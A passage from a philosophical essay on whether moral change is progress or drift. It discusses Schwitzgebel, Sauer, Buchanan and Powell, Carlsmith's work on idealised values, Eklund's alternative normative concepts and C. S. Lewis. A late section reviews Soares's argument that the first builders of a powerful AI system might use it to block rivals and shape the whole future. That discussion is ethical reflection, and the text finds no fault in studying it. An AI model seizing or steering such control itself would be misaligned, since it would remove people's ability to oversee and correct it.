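Schwitzgebel contrasted the random walk with the theory that history bends towards justice, on which each parameter has a best value, say +0.8 for the first, that cultures tend to approach. A culture that began at −0.6 might move to −0.4, −0.1, back to −0.2 and then to +0.2. A culture already near +0.8 would usually stay there, or return if it strayed. He called such points magnetic values. If values are drifting, no position should be hard to leave, and trends should be temporary and go in both directions. He proposed that researchers test this by comparing the moral values of many cultures over centuries or millennia, but he had no results yet. He said that the optimist in him hoped that history bends towards justice, while the pessimist feared that values drift.

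A reader of Yudkowsky's post had suggested a simpler version in 2008, which was to count how often moral judgements that changed early in history later changed back. Random drift should produce more reversals than a steady tendency. Another reader replied that people may avoid returning to a position they have rejected, in which case drift would produce few reversals too. A commenter made a similar objection to Schwitzgebel, describing a random walk with momentum, where a step in one direction makes another in the same direction more likely. The path would look purposeful even though its first few steps were pure chance.

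Schwitzgebel's answer was to compare cultures. If each society's early steps are due to chance, momentum will carry different societies in different directions. If ten societies that had never been in contact all changed their views about punishing the relatives of criminals, and each change were equally likely to go either way, the probability that all ten would move in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. So agreement among separate societies would be good evidence against drift. But separate societies are hard to find, because ideas spread through trade and migration, and conquerors often impose their morals on the people they defeat. If nine of the ten had copied the first, their agreement would be hardly better evidence than a single case.

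Copying can still be informative if people do it freely. Another reader of the 2008 post proposed bringing two societies together and counting how many members of each would convert to the other's morality. This would measure which morality people find more attractive once they know both, regardless of which came later. But a morality might attract converts because it is easy to live by, or because its followers are rich.

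History could also have a direction that has nothing to do with justice. The philosopher François Kammerer suggested to Schwitzgebel that capitalism might come to dominate everywhere, which would be a direction but not a moral one. A commenter thought that larger cooperating groups would outcompete smaller ones, so loyalty would widen from clans to tribes, nations and eventually humanity. The wider loyalty is probably an improvement by our standard, but competitive success does not make it one. If some values are magnetic, then, moral change is not a random walk, but it may not be progress either.

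Evidence about people's reasons for changing their minds would be more useful. One reader proposed checking whether people today have fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. This test can reveal a fault in a person's present ideals without showing which of the three preferences she should change, so she can expect to learn something without knowing what it will be. It doesn't favour our values just because they are ours. But greater consistency would be at most one sign of improvement.

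Better factual beliefs are stronger evidence of progress. Suppose people in year 1 and year 500 both think that beings with minds and feelings like theirs deserve equal treatment, and by year 500 they have discovered that some group they had mistreated has such minds. If they then treat the group as equals, they have corrected a mistake by applying a principle they held all along. On the fixed standard, this is one of the clearest cases of moral progress, though some readers denied that it was progress in the sense Yudkowsky meant, because the principle had not changed. Such corrections also give moral change a direction, because discoveries about other people's minds and bodies are easier to keep than to undo. But this argument applies only to moral changes that depended on facts, and historians would have to show which ones did.

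### Sauer's case for a direction

In *Moral Teleology*, Hanno Sauer (2023), a philosopher at Utrecht University, argued that social change is biased towards moral improvement, though he believed neither in a final state of perfection nor in moral facts independent of our minds. Without this bias, he wrote, we would expect improvement, stagnation and decline to alternate with little or no pattern. He thought that we instead find fairly steady improvement in the historical record, beginning at different times in different places.

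Part of Sauer's evidence concerns political power. He reported that democracies have become more numerous and more democratic, despite setbacks. He used the Polity IV index, which scores governments from −10 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic) and classes those scoring 5 or more as democracies. For changes in people's values he relied on the World Values Survey, which has tracked attitudes in many countries since 1981. Respondents have become less attached to traditional authority and more concerned with tolerance, participation and self-expression. Each generation has been more liberal than the one before, and has not returned to its parents' views as it aged.

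This is good evidence that attitudes have changed in one direction in recent decades, but weaker evidence that the change is progress. Forty years is too short to rule out momentum, which Schwitzgebel thought might last for decades or centuries within a culture. The attitudes also correlate with economic development, as they would if growing wealth were driving them. And the survey doesn't show whether it is better to be less traditional, so a devout person could accept every figure in it and conclude that the world was in moral decline.

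Sauer emphasized that the changes fit together. Societies do not usually turn against discrimination while also turning against democracy and embracing wars of conquest. This counts against the model of 26 values that each drift separately. But if the values move as a package, they may amount to only one or two independent quantities, and a single quantity can easily drift far in one direction by chance. Their coherence is therefore weaker evidence against a random walk than it first appears, unless the same package emerged in societies that did not learn it from each other.

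He acknowledged that the worst exception was factory farming, whose cruelty is on a scale without historical precedent. Depending on the moral status of animals, he allowed, it might cancel everything humans have gained. This is a problem for his conclusion, but it also weakens Subhan's suspicion a little, because it shows that people who judge by present standards do not always favour the present.

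Sauer's account of the causes is more helpful than his figures. He argued that people deliberately copy arrangements that work and move to places where life is better. Around 975, the emperor Otto I granted privileges to traders at Magdeburg, in modern Germany. The city's law came to hold individuals responsible for their own crimes, so that a father no longer had to answer for a murder committed by his son. Other towns had begun to copy the law by 1038, and more than 80 eventually did. Sauer thought the law was attractive to copy because punishing only the culprit is fairer and deters crime better. So fairness helped the law spread, and the improvement was not an accident.

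The mechanism works best for people who can choose. A law that is fair to merchants may spread by attracting them, but it can spread just as well if it exploits people who cannot leave or protest. Animals can do neither, which may be why the worst exception concerns them. Sauer relied on social movements to bring in the excluded, and argued that unsuccessful movements leave society much as it was while successful ones improve it. That is too optimistic, since some successful movements have made their societies much worse.

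He also replied to the charge that any judgement of progress is circular, arguing that later values grew out of earlier ones through experience. If a society of chess players woke up one morning as poker players, they would have no good reason to call chess inferior. He compared moral change instead to a society in which some people found that chess served them badly, asked for rules more like those of poker, and adopted more of them as they proved popular.

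Values that develop from earlier ones are not necessarily progress, however, because each step of a random walk also starts where the last one ended. The test is whether people gave up the old rules because the rules failed by standards they already accepted. Sauer believed that they did. This is plausible for Magdeburg, but he would need to establish it case by case, and the survey data do not record people's reasons.

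The long period before the improvements is a further difficulty for Sauer, who admitted that for most of human history virtually nothing happened that would support his thesis. He compared morality to economic growth, which was also negligible for millennia, and suggested that moral progress comes in bursts that start slowly, accelerate and level off. A random walk can produce a similar pattern. Schwitzgebel's parameters cannot go beyond −1 or +1, so if they turn back at those limits, the typical distance between past ages and the present stops growing at about 4.2. Measured from the present, the remote past would look uniformly bad, followed by rapid recent improvement. Sauer can reply that child mortality and democracy have their own units and need not be measured by their distance from our values.

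The American philosopher Michael Huemer held instead that liberal values are objectively correct, and that over the past three centuries people with fewer biases noticed this and influenced everyone else. Sauer objected that people could reason, and argued against bias, long before then, so reasoning alone does not explain why the changes came so late. He preferred an explanation from cultural history, in which the medieval church's marriage rules weakened clans and gradually made people more individualistic. On that explanation, something other than the discovery of a moral truth caused the change. A defender of the fixed standard would have to ask whether people freed from their clans saw more clearly what they had always valued or came to value something else. Sauer thought that people everywhere already shared the same basic values, which would favour the first answer.

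### Judging the judges

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell thought that our confidence in moral progress should depend on the circumstances in which we judge it. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), they refused to define progress as closeness to the norms we now accept, because people have often been wrong about morality and the causes of their errors persist. They offered a provisional list of types of progress and expected later generations to revise it. Allan Gibbard, reviewing the book, nonetheless wrote that progress over recent centuries has been vast and seems undeniable. Progress would also seem undeniable to a reviewer in a society whose values were drifting at random, so the conditions that Buchanan and Powell described are important.

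They argued that a judgement about progress is more reliable if the people who make it have good factual information, hear from those whom the old arrangement excluded, know how norms have changed before, and guard against predictable biases. Inequality is a powerful source of bias, which they illustrated with a letter from an aristocratic woman to her daughter before the French Revolution, quoted by the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville. She writes as an affectionate grandmother, then mentions that the authorities have punished her neighbours for a tax protest, breaking the leader on the wheel and hanging thirteen others, and calls it a fine example.

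Discrimination can also produce false evidence that seems to justify it. If a society denies women education and confines them to menial work, they will have little chance to show their abilities, and everyday experience will seem to confirm the belief that they lack them. Once the society lifts the restrictions, people can see that the belief was false. They can then judge the restrictions better than their ancestors could, because they have evidence their ancestors lacked and not merely because they live later.

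This is these authors' best answer to Subhan because it gives a reason to prefer one generation's judgement without measuring how close it is to ours. It could even favour the past, for instance if a government has since suppressed criticism. But the answer isn't wholly neutral. An aristocrat could accept that facts matter and still deny that peasants deserve a hearing. Buchanan and Powell can point out that she would learn more by listening to them, but this doesn't show that she must care about what she learns.

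Buchanan and Powell, like Albersmeier, did not count lucky improvements as moral progress. So if values had drifted by chance and ended up good by our standard, nobody would deserve credit for moral insight.

In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (2016), Buchanan and Powell proposed a cause for one of the main trends, the extension of moral concern to outsiders. They argued that people develop a morality that favours their own group in response to signs that other groups threaten them, and can develop a more inclusive one when they grow up in safety. If so, recent tolerance did not arise by chance. A return of war, epidemic disease or extreme insecurity could still reverse it, as could a politician who persuaded people that outsiders were dangerous.

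## Whether there is one human standard, and why follow it (2017–2026)

If growing up in safety makes people generous towards outsiders and growing up in fear makes them hostile, the same child could have become either kind of adult. A defender of the fixed standard wants to say that one of these adults does better by our standard. She can say so only if we have a definite standard, and even then someone can ask why we should follow it.

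### Alfred, Harriet and the novel

Joe Carlsmith had been inclined to think that we should value whatever an idealised version of us would value, but in 2021 he explained why he doubted that this gives us a standard with much authority. On the view he examined, a thing is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have a favourable attitude towards it after some process of idealisation. Yudkowsky would reject the "because", since he refused to cite our attitudes as the reason for saving a child. But on his account, what a person's word "right" refers to still depends on what she would value after hearing the arguments. If there is no definite answer to what she would value, there is none to what she means by "right".

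Two of Carlsmith's examples show where idealisation becomes difficult. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really an unconscious robot. If he found out, he would stop worrying about its happiness, though his underlying values would be the same. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Saying that Harriet really wishes her colleague well means siding with one of her desires against another, and no fact about the colleague requires that. Carlsmith suspected that people find idealisation attractive partly because they think of cases like Alfred's, when it is mostly needed for cases like Harriet's.

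If a machine had its goal written in its memory, we could make it more intelligent and then check that the goal was still there. People have no such record. Their desires, habits and principles are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into settled values, so there are no earlier settled values to check the result against.

Carlsmith imagined a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of reasoning but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to her considers it a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. Ideal reflection seems to include reading the novel if it means taking in everything there is to know, but not if it means staying true to what she cares about.

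### Two arguments in two orders

Yudkowsky admitted that even the order in which someone hears arguments can matter. For example, Nora trusts both her strong reactions to particular cases and simple general principles, and she has never decided which to give up when they conflict. She is about to hear two arguments.

- The argument for principles: your reactions come from your upbringing, and you would have had others if you had grown up elsewhere. So when a strong reaction conflicts with a simple principle, give up the reaction.
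- The argument for reactions: every simple principle that philosophers have proposed requires something monstrous in some case. So when a simple principle conflicts with a strong reaction, give up the principle.

If Nora hears the argument for principles first, she accepts it and stops relying on her reactions. The argument for reactions then does not persuade her, because she had judged things monstrous only by her reactions. If she hears the argument for reactions first, she accepts that one. The argument for principles then looks to her like one more simple principle, that we should distrust whatever we owe to our upbringing. Following it would mean distrusting her horror of cruelty, so she rejects it. In both cases she has heard the same two arguments and made no factual mistake, and hearing them again would not change her mind.

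Suppose she compares three futures. She counts only people's total welfare if she trusts principles, but if she trusts her reactions, she also counts the special ties between parents and children and gives them equal weight.

| Future | Welfare | Family ties | Score if she hears the argument for principles first | Score if she hears the argument for reactions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: expert nurseries bring up all children | 10 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
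| D: parents bring up their own children | 6 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| E: nobody looks after the children | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Nora's idealised values rank C above D if she hears the two arguments in one order, and below D if she hears them in the other. So if by "better" she means better by those values, "C is better than D" is neither true nor false until something settles the order. Hearing both arguments at once would not help, because she would have to weigh them against each other, and the arguments are about how much weight to give principles and reactions.

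Perhaps one way of reflecting is best for everybody, whatever they now think. Carlsmith found full information the most appealing candidate, because a person who knew everything could not be missing anything. But Nora's problem is not ignorance, and full information would also require a mind utterly unlike ours. Carlsmith pictured a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light moving between tiny machines. This being tells him that the patterns are something like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a field of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith couldn't tell whether the being had discovered something precious or gone badly astray, and few people would let an ant with a mind that large decide what is good for ants.

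Nora's own opinions about how to reflect might settle the matter instead. Coherent extrapolated volition works partly in this way, since it depends on what we would want if we were more like the people we wish we were. But Nora has no settled opinion on this question. Harriet does, because she wishes to be rid of her spite, but that wish is itself a desire, and we would have to explain why it outranks the spite. This approach also makes people infallible about how to reflect. If someone preferred to fix his beliefs early and avoid all further evidence, we could not say that he had chosen badly.

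If we ask instead how Nora would choose to reflect once she had reflected well, the question is circular. Each of the two later Noras would approve of the order that produced her. Carlsmith pointed out that almost any process can pass this test, because if we brainwashed someone into loving paperclips, they might well thank us for it. Adding more checks doesn't help either. We could imagine ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years, but we could also imagine a hundred copies, or a billion years, and Carlsmith found no natural place to stop.

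### What remains of "better by ours"

A defender can reply that the fixed standard is merely vague. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but some men are certainly bald. Similarly, one future may be better than another on every reasonable way of reflecting, even if some comparisons have no answer. In Nora's case, E is definitely the worst of the three. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that many of his possible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as they could, so a life of eating bricks would be a mistake even by a vague standard.

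This works only if we know which ways of reflecting are reasonable, so it faces Koons's problem of corrupted responses again. If we exclude a way of reflecting because it leaves a slaveholder's contempt intact, we have used our verdict on slavery to choose the test that was supposed to confirm that verdict.

Vagueness also matters more here than with baldness, because the unclear cases may be the important ones. The American blogger Scott Alexander compared moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco area. The Red Line and the Green Line share a track as far as West Oakland, then one goes to Richmond and the other to Warm Springs. A passenger who has only travelled on the shared stretch has had no reason to choose between them.

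Theories of what makes a life go well follow the same pattern. Some philosophers think it is pleasure, others think it is getting what one wants, and others list goods such as knowledge and friendship. At present all three theories recommend much the same things, since health, money and schooling usually bring people more of each. They would conflict if we could create beings who felt constant bliss but never learned or decided anything. If our standard resembles the train map, we can use it to judge the slaveholders of 1800, who dealt with human beings much like us. But it may not answer the questions that people face in 2500, for which a fixed standard seemed most useful.

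The defender may still hope that people who reflect in different ways would reach the same conclusions if they continued for long enough. Carlsmith allowed for this possibility, and nobody has direct evidence for or against it.

Some people think we should still act on the hope that reflection leads everyone to the same values. If it does, they say, we gain by following it, and if it doesn't, we lose nothing, because no outcome is then better than another. One of Carlsmith's readers objected that a person with firm convictions does have something to lose. A woman who has given her life to fighting poverty might come out of a long process of reflection caring about something else, and that process would be only one of many she could have gone through. This objection seems right, because people care which values they end up with even if reflection doesn't lead everyone to the same ones.

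Carlsmith himself preferred to treat some of these questions as matters of choice. One of his friends was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answered that his friend could reject that self, since what he would become under certain conditions is one more fact for him to respond to. "Your counterfactual self does not bind you," he wrote. In a sense such choices cannot be mistaken, because they create a standard rather than try to match one. A reader thought "infallible" was the wrong word for such choices, as it would be for someone's taste in food.

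If Nora has a choice only where her reasonable ways of reflecting disagree, she can still go wrong, unlike Yudkowsky's second calculator, which is right whatever it displays. She can choose between C and D, but she would be wrong to choose E. Her descendants would be in a similar position. If they moved all children into nurseries, they would be deciding something she had left open, neither correcting her nor going wrong by her standard. The objection that the fixed standard leaves no room for progress relied on every change in values being either a correction or a departure, and this would be a third kind.

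### Speaker, culture or species

So far "ours" has meant one person's standard. A defender who wants to judge whole generations may have a larger group in mind.

If "ours" means the speaker's own values, we know whose reflection to consult. But then a slaveholder whom no argument could move is not mistaken, in his own sense of "right", when he calls slavery right.

If "our values" means a culture's values, we have to say which culture's. A Quaker in Virginia in 1770 belonged to a religious community that was turning against slavery and to a colony that depended on it. Suppose that he opposed slavery, and that the colony's values would have allowed it even after full reflection. If he used "right" to refer to the colony's values, he was wrong to oppose slavery, but if he used it to refer to the Quakers' values, he may have been right. We would be inclined to choose the Quakers' values, but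 only because we agree with them.

If "ours" means the human species, the slaveholder can be mistaken after all, but this reading works only if humans would agree after reflection, at least on the most important questions. The British writer C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that the moral teachings of different cultures have been broadly similar, and added an appendix of illustrative quotations. This similarity is some reason to expect agreement, though Carlsmith noted in 2024 that Lewis did not claim the quotations proved it. Shared maxims can also conceal disagreement about whom they protect; many slaveholding societies, for example, taught people to be kind to their neighbours.

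We can state the cost of a wider reading exactly. Let *A*(*G*) be the set of moral comparisons on which all the members of a group *G* would agree after reflection. If *G* is part of a larger group *H*, then everything that all the members of *H* agree on, the members of *G* agree on too:

if *G* ⊆ *H*, then *A*(*H*) ⊆ *A*(*G*)

Adding people can therefore only remove comparisons from the list. If even one living slaveholder would reject every argument against slavery, the condemnation of slavery drops off the list for the whole species. We could count him as an exception, but we would have to explain why without saying that he is cruel. We could also let strong majorities decide, but then an act could be right because enough people would favour it.

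The species reading, like a definition that uses "actually", needs a date to exclude people in 2500. "Ours" would then have to mean something like the standard of human beings up to now, and it is hard to see why the word would have come to refer to exactly that.

No single reading gives a defender everything she wants. She may do best to let the group depend on the question, as David Lewis did when he allowed a speaker to narrow "we" after discovering that people differed. We can reasonably hope to speak for nearly everyone who has lived when we condemn slavery, but we may be speaking only for ourselves when we say that parents should bring up their own children. We would then sometimes have to find out how much we share with other people before we knew how much we had claimed.

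### Ought and ought*

Even if the standard were definite, we could still ask why we should follow it and not another group's standard. Matti Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017) is about this question. Normative concepts, such as "good", "right" and "ought", are the ones we use to evaluate and guide what people do. Eklund imagined a community that speaks a language much like English. Its words "good", "right" and "ought" guide its members just as ours guide us, but they refer to different properties.

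Horgan and Timmons had asked whether such people disagree with us. Eklund was interested in what happens when one person understands both sets of concepts. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) summed up the problem with a case in which I know that I ought to do one thing but also know that I ought\* to do something incompatible with it, where "ought\*" expresses the other community's concept.

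For example, Dana has a sick father who wants her company, and a hospital abroad has offered her a job in which she would save many lives. Suppose she ought to stay and ought\* to go, and she is certain of both. She wants to know which to act on, but she will find it surprisingly hard to put that question into words.

- "Ought I to do what I ought to do, or what I ought\* to do?" The answer is trivial, because of course she ought to do what she ought to do.
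- "Ought\* I to do what I ought to do, or what I ought\* to do?" This has an equally trivial answer in favour of going.
- "Which of the two concepts is better?" The other community has its own word "better", which favours its own concept, so this question is no more neutral.
- "Which concept should I follow, in a neutral sense of 'should'?" Dana would have to say what the neutral word refers to. If it refers to some third property, she has a third concept, and can ask why she should follow that one.

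Eklund called what Dana is trying to ask "the further question." In his review of Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson described the book's starting point as whether our actual normative concepts are the best ones for the job. This description has the same difficulty, because "best" is a normative word.

Eklund's main target was a position he called ardent realism. As Drake (2020) explained in *Review of Matti Eklund, "Choosing Normative Concepts"*, ardent realists think that reality itself favors some ways of valuing and acting over others. But if our word "right" and the other community's word both pick out real properties, reality contains both, and Dana could know all the facts about them and still not know what to do. Eklund argued that an ardent realist cannot express the further question of which one to follow without either making its answer trivial or changing the subject.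 Clarke-Doane had developed normative pluralism by comparison with mathematics, and Eklund argued in an article that this view raises in effect the same challenge. If rival moralities are like rival geometries, each may be true of its own subject. A surveyor can measure the ground to find out which geometry to use, but Dana has nothing comparable to measure to find out which morality to follow.

Realists could avoid the problem if the role a concept plays in guiding people settled what it refers to. In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund calls two concepts conflicting alternatives if they have the same role but pick out different properties. If role settled reference, there could be no such pairs, and "ought\*" would mean what "ought" means. But concepts with slightly different roles could still compete. For example, the other community might feel a little less guilt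 than we do when they fail to do what they ought\* to do, and Dana would be no better off.

Someone who thinks that "right" picks out a fixed standard can hardly avoid the problem this way, because on their view communities with different standards refer to different things even when their words play the same role. Yudkowsky could say that the Pebblesorters' word plays a different role from ours, since it concerns only heaps, but he could not say this about descendants who organised their lives, laws and consciences around a different standard. So his view implies that Eklund's conflicting alternatives are possible.

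Others have looked for something that would give one concept authority over its rivals. In a 2019 review of Eklund's *Choosing Normative Concepts*, Matthew Bedke thought that people sympathetic to ardent realism would do better to start from how we experience normativity, as guidance with authority of its own. Recognising a duty does feel like this, but the Pebblesorters presumably have the same feeling when they look at a heap of 23 pebbles, so the feeling alone can't show which standard has that authority.

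McPherson (2017), in *Authoritatively Normative Concepts*, analysed the "ought" of practical decisions by appealing to norms that belong to the activity of choosing non-arbitrarily. A chess player is subject to the rules of chess just because she is playing, and someone trying to choose non-arbitrarily is likewise already subject to the norms of that activity. A standard objection to such accounts is that they give no reason to take part in this activity rather than a slightly different one with other norms. McPherson thought his version could answer this objection, and Dana's case suggests why. By asking for a reason to prefer one concept, she has already started to choose non-arbitrarily.

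It is less clear that these norms would determine which concept she should prefer. If they require only that she have reasons and apply them consistently, a person who follows "ought\*" can satisfy them too. If they require more, someone could ask why the extra requirements are part of non-arbitrary choice itself and not just one community's idea of it.

### Choosing the standard because it is right

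Yudkowsky answers that we choose the human standard because it is right. This leaves Dana with no further question, because her "should" already refers to our standard, so she should do what she ought to do. The Pebblesorters can give a parallel answer, which makes Yudkowsky's look circular. Whether the circularity is harmful depends on what we use the answer for.

Treating our standard's approval of itself as evidence in its favour is harmful, as Yudkowsky agreed. Self-approval is still a meaningful test, because a standard can fail it. The rule "do whatever most of your neighbours do" fails in a town where most people do whatever their grandmothers advise, because following it there means abandoning it and asking one's grandmother. Our own standard gives weight to argument, so it can likewise require us to give up some of our present verdicts. We can therefore use this test to find faults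 in parts of our morality, but not to show that our morality as a whole is better than another that also passes.

Using the standard to decide what to do seems harmless, since Dana has to act on something. If she waited for a justification that relied on no standard, she would be staying with her father in the meantime, and so doing what our standard requires without having chosen to. An answer can give her a good reason even if it persuades only people who already share her standard.

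C. S. Lewis thought the circle more damaging than this. In *The Abolition of Man* he imagined a generation with the power to decide what all later generations will value, including whether they will keep a sense of duty. He argued that this generation's own sense of duty cannot help it decide, because that sense is on trial and "cannot also be the judge". Carlsmith replied that people can be both judge and judged. If someone offered to make us stop loving joy and start loving suffering, we could refuse because accepting would lead us to create a world full of suffering. We would be confused only if we imagined that some authority outside us had given the answer.

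This reply shows that we can use our values to decide whether to keep them, but not that we will decide well. A slaveholder offered a pill that would make him feel sympathy for the people he owned could refuse it in the same way, on the ground that he would then free them and ruin his family. This circular reasoning protects whatever values a person starts with, so anyone who relies on it has a strong reason to look for conflicts among their own values before making any of them permanent.

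### Fingerprints on the future

A decision like the one C. S. Lewis imagined also comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Nate Soares thought that whoever first built a sufficiently powerful system might have to use it to stop others from causing a catastrophe, and so might be able to influence the whole future. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) agreed with critics that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. He wrote that the future should be great "on its own terms", without the moral opinions of today's humanity or any part of it locked in. He used the Romans to make this point, as Yudkowsky had used Archimedes. He wanted the group to remove the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that allowed for moral growth.

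Soares was optimistic that this could work. He thought anyone who did it properly would reach much the same result. He guessed that if someone extrapolated only his own values, the result would hardly differ from extrapolating everyone's, perhaps because his extrapolated self would choose to consult everyone.

One commenter objected that the phrase "on its own terms" has no clear meaning. The present is good by his terms, he wrote, but the present has no terms, because it doesn't care about anything. He argued that "there is no neutral procedure" for letting values develop, since most of the many available procedures are bad and people have to rely on their own values to recognise a good one. He added that even our opinions about how to extrapolate people's preferences are preferences. He thought we could accept this and still try to be fair to everyone.

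A defender of the post replied that human brains are very similar, and that he expected people to agree after reflection about whether to enslave others, if not about whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla. He added that people who merely want different lives can live differently. He also suggested that people who discuss morality, like people who discuss the rules of chess, are trying to describe one thing and can be mistaken about it. The critic answered that a person who is unsure of a chess rule can look it up, but that he was unsure how much he cared about the suffering of fish and thought that learning everything about fish would not fully resolve this.

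The two sides were partly talking about different ways the builders could influence the result. The group that builds the machine can avoid favouring its own values over other people's, which was Soares's main concern, as his defender pointed out. But as the critic rightly insisted, the group can't avoid favouring human values over the Pebblesorters', or some ideas of good reflection over others. Nora's case suggests that the choice among ideas of good reflection could matter a good deal even if everyone had an equal say.

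The debate also helps to answer the charge that the fixed standard is parochial. Our concern for people's control over their own lives gives us a reason not to impose our opinions on later generations, and Soares's hope that the future will outgrow us is also one of our values. A Roman whose standard gave no weight to these values would have no such reason for restraint. The charge of parochialism is therefore a reason to apply our standard more carefully, not a reason to use no standard.

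### Old birds and poultry-keepers

C. S. Lewis did not think this kind of restraint would be enough. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and compared two ways of passing on values. A Roman father who teaches his son that it is noble to die for one's country, and believes it himself, is like a grown bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who doesn't believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, is like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis concluded that without a law that binds teachers and pupils alike, shaping later generations can only be tyranny. This is a serious objection to the fixed standard, because on that view a parent who teaches her values to a child appeals to nothing beyond the standard she already has.

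Carlsmith answered first that this would not show that there is an objective law, because an alarming conclusion may be true. He then pointed out that if shaping people's values is tyranny, ordinary parents and teachers are guilty of it as well as people with unusual power, and nobody can bring up a child innocently. A parent could not avoid it by encouraging only what her child already values, because a small child has few settled values. There may be no fact about whether a three-year-old is at heart generous or selfish.

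He also thought that C. S. Lewis had confused changing a person's values with affecting which people will exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who will want only paperclips. You can divert it towards another button, which will create Bob, who will love joy and beauty and be glad to be alive. If you create Bob, you haven't altered Alice's brain. You may know exactly how Bob will choose, but he still chooses for his own reasons, and nobody has forced him. Our decisions about the distant future mostly affect who will be born, so they are more like diverting the boulder than like altering Alice.

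This makes some influence over later values acceptable, but the ordinary rules about influence still apply. Carlsmith suggested that it matters whether people agree to an influence, understand it and can opt out, and whether it works through argument or by altering their brains directly. He thought these rules would hold whether or not there was an objective moral law, since someone can believe in such a law without approving of brainwashing people into obeying it. He also did not think that standing back was always better. If nobody tries to influence the future, accident and natural selection will still shape it, and they have already produced smallpox and parasitic wasps.

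Carlsmith admitted that someone could create new people and still be a tyrant. He imagined a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Nobody's mind has been altered against their will, and everyone is content with their own values. If we judged each generation only by whether its members approved of their own values, we would have no complaint. We have to use our own standard to object that this future lacks variety, independence and people who might have disagreed with the dictator.
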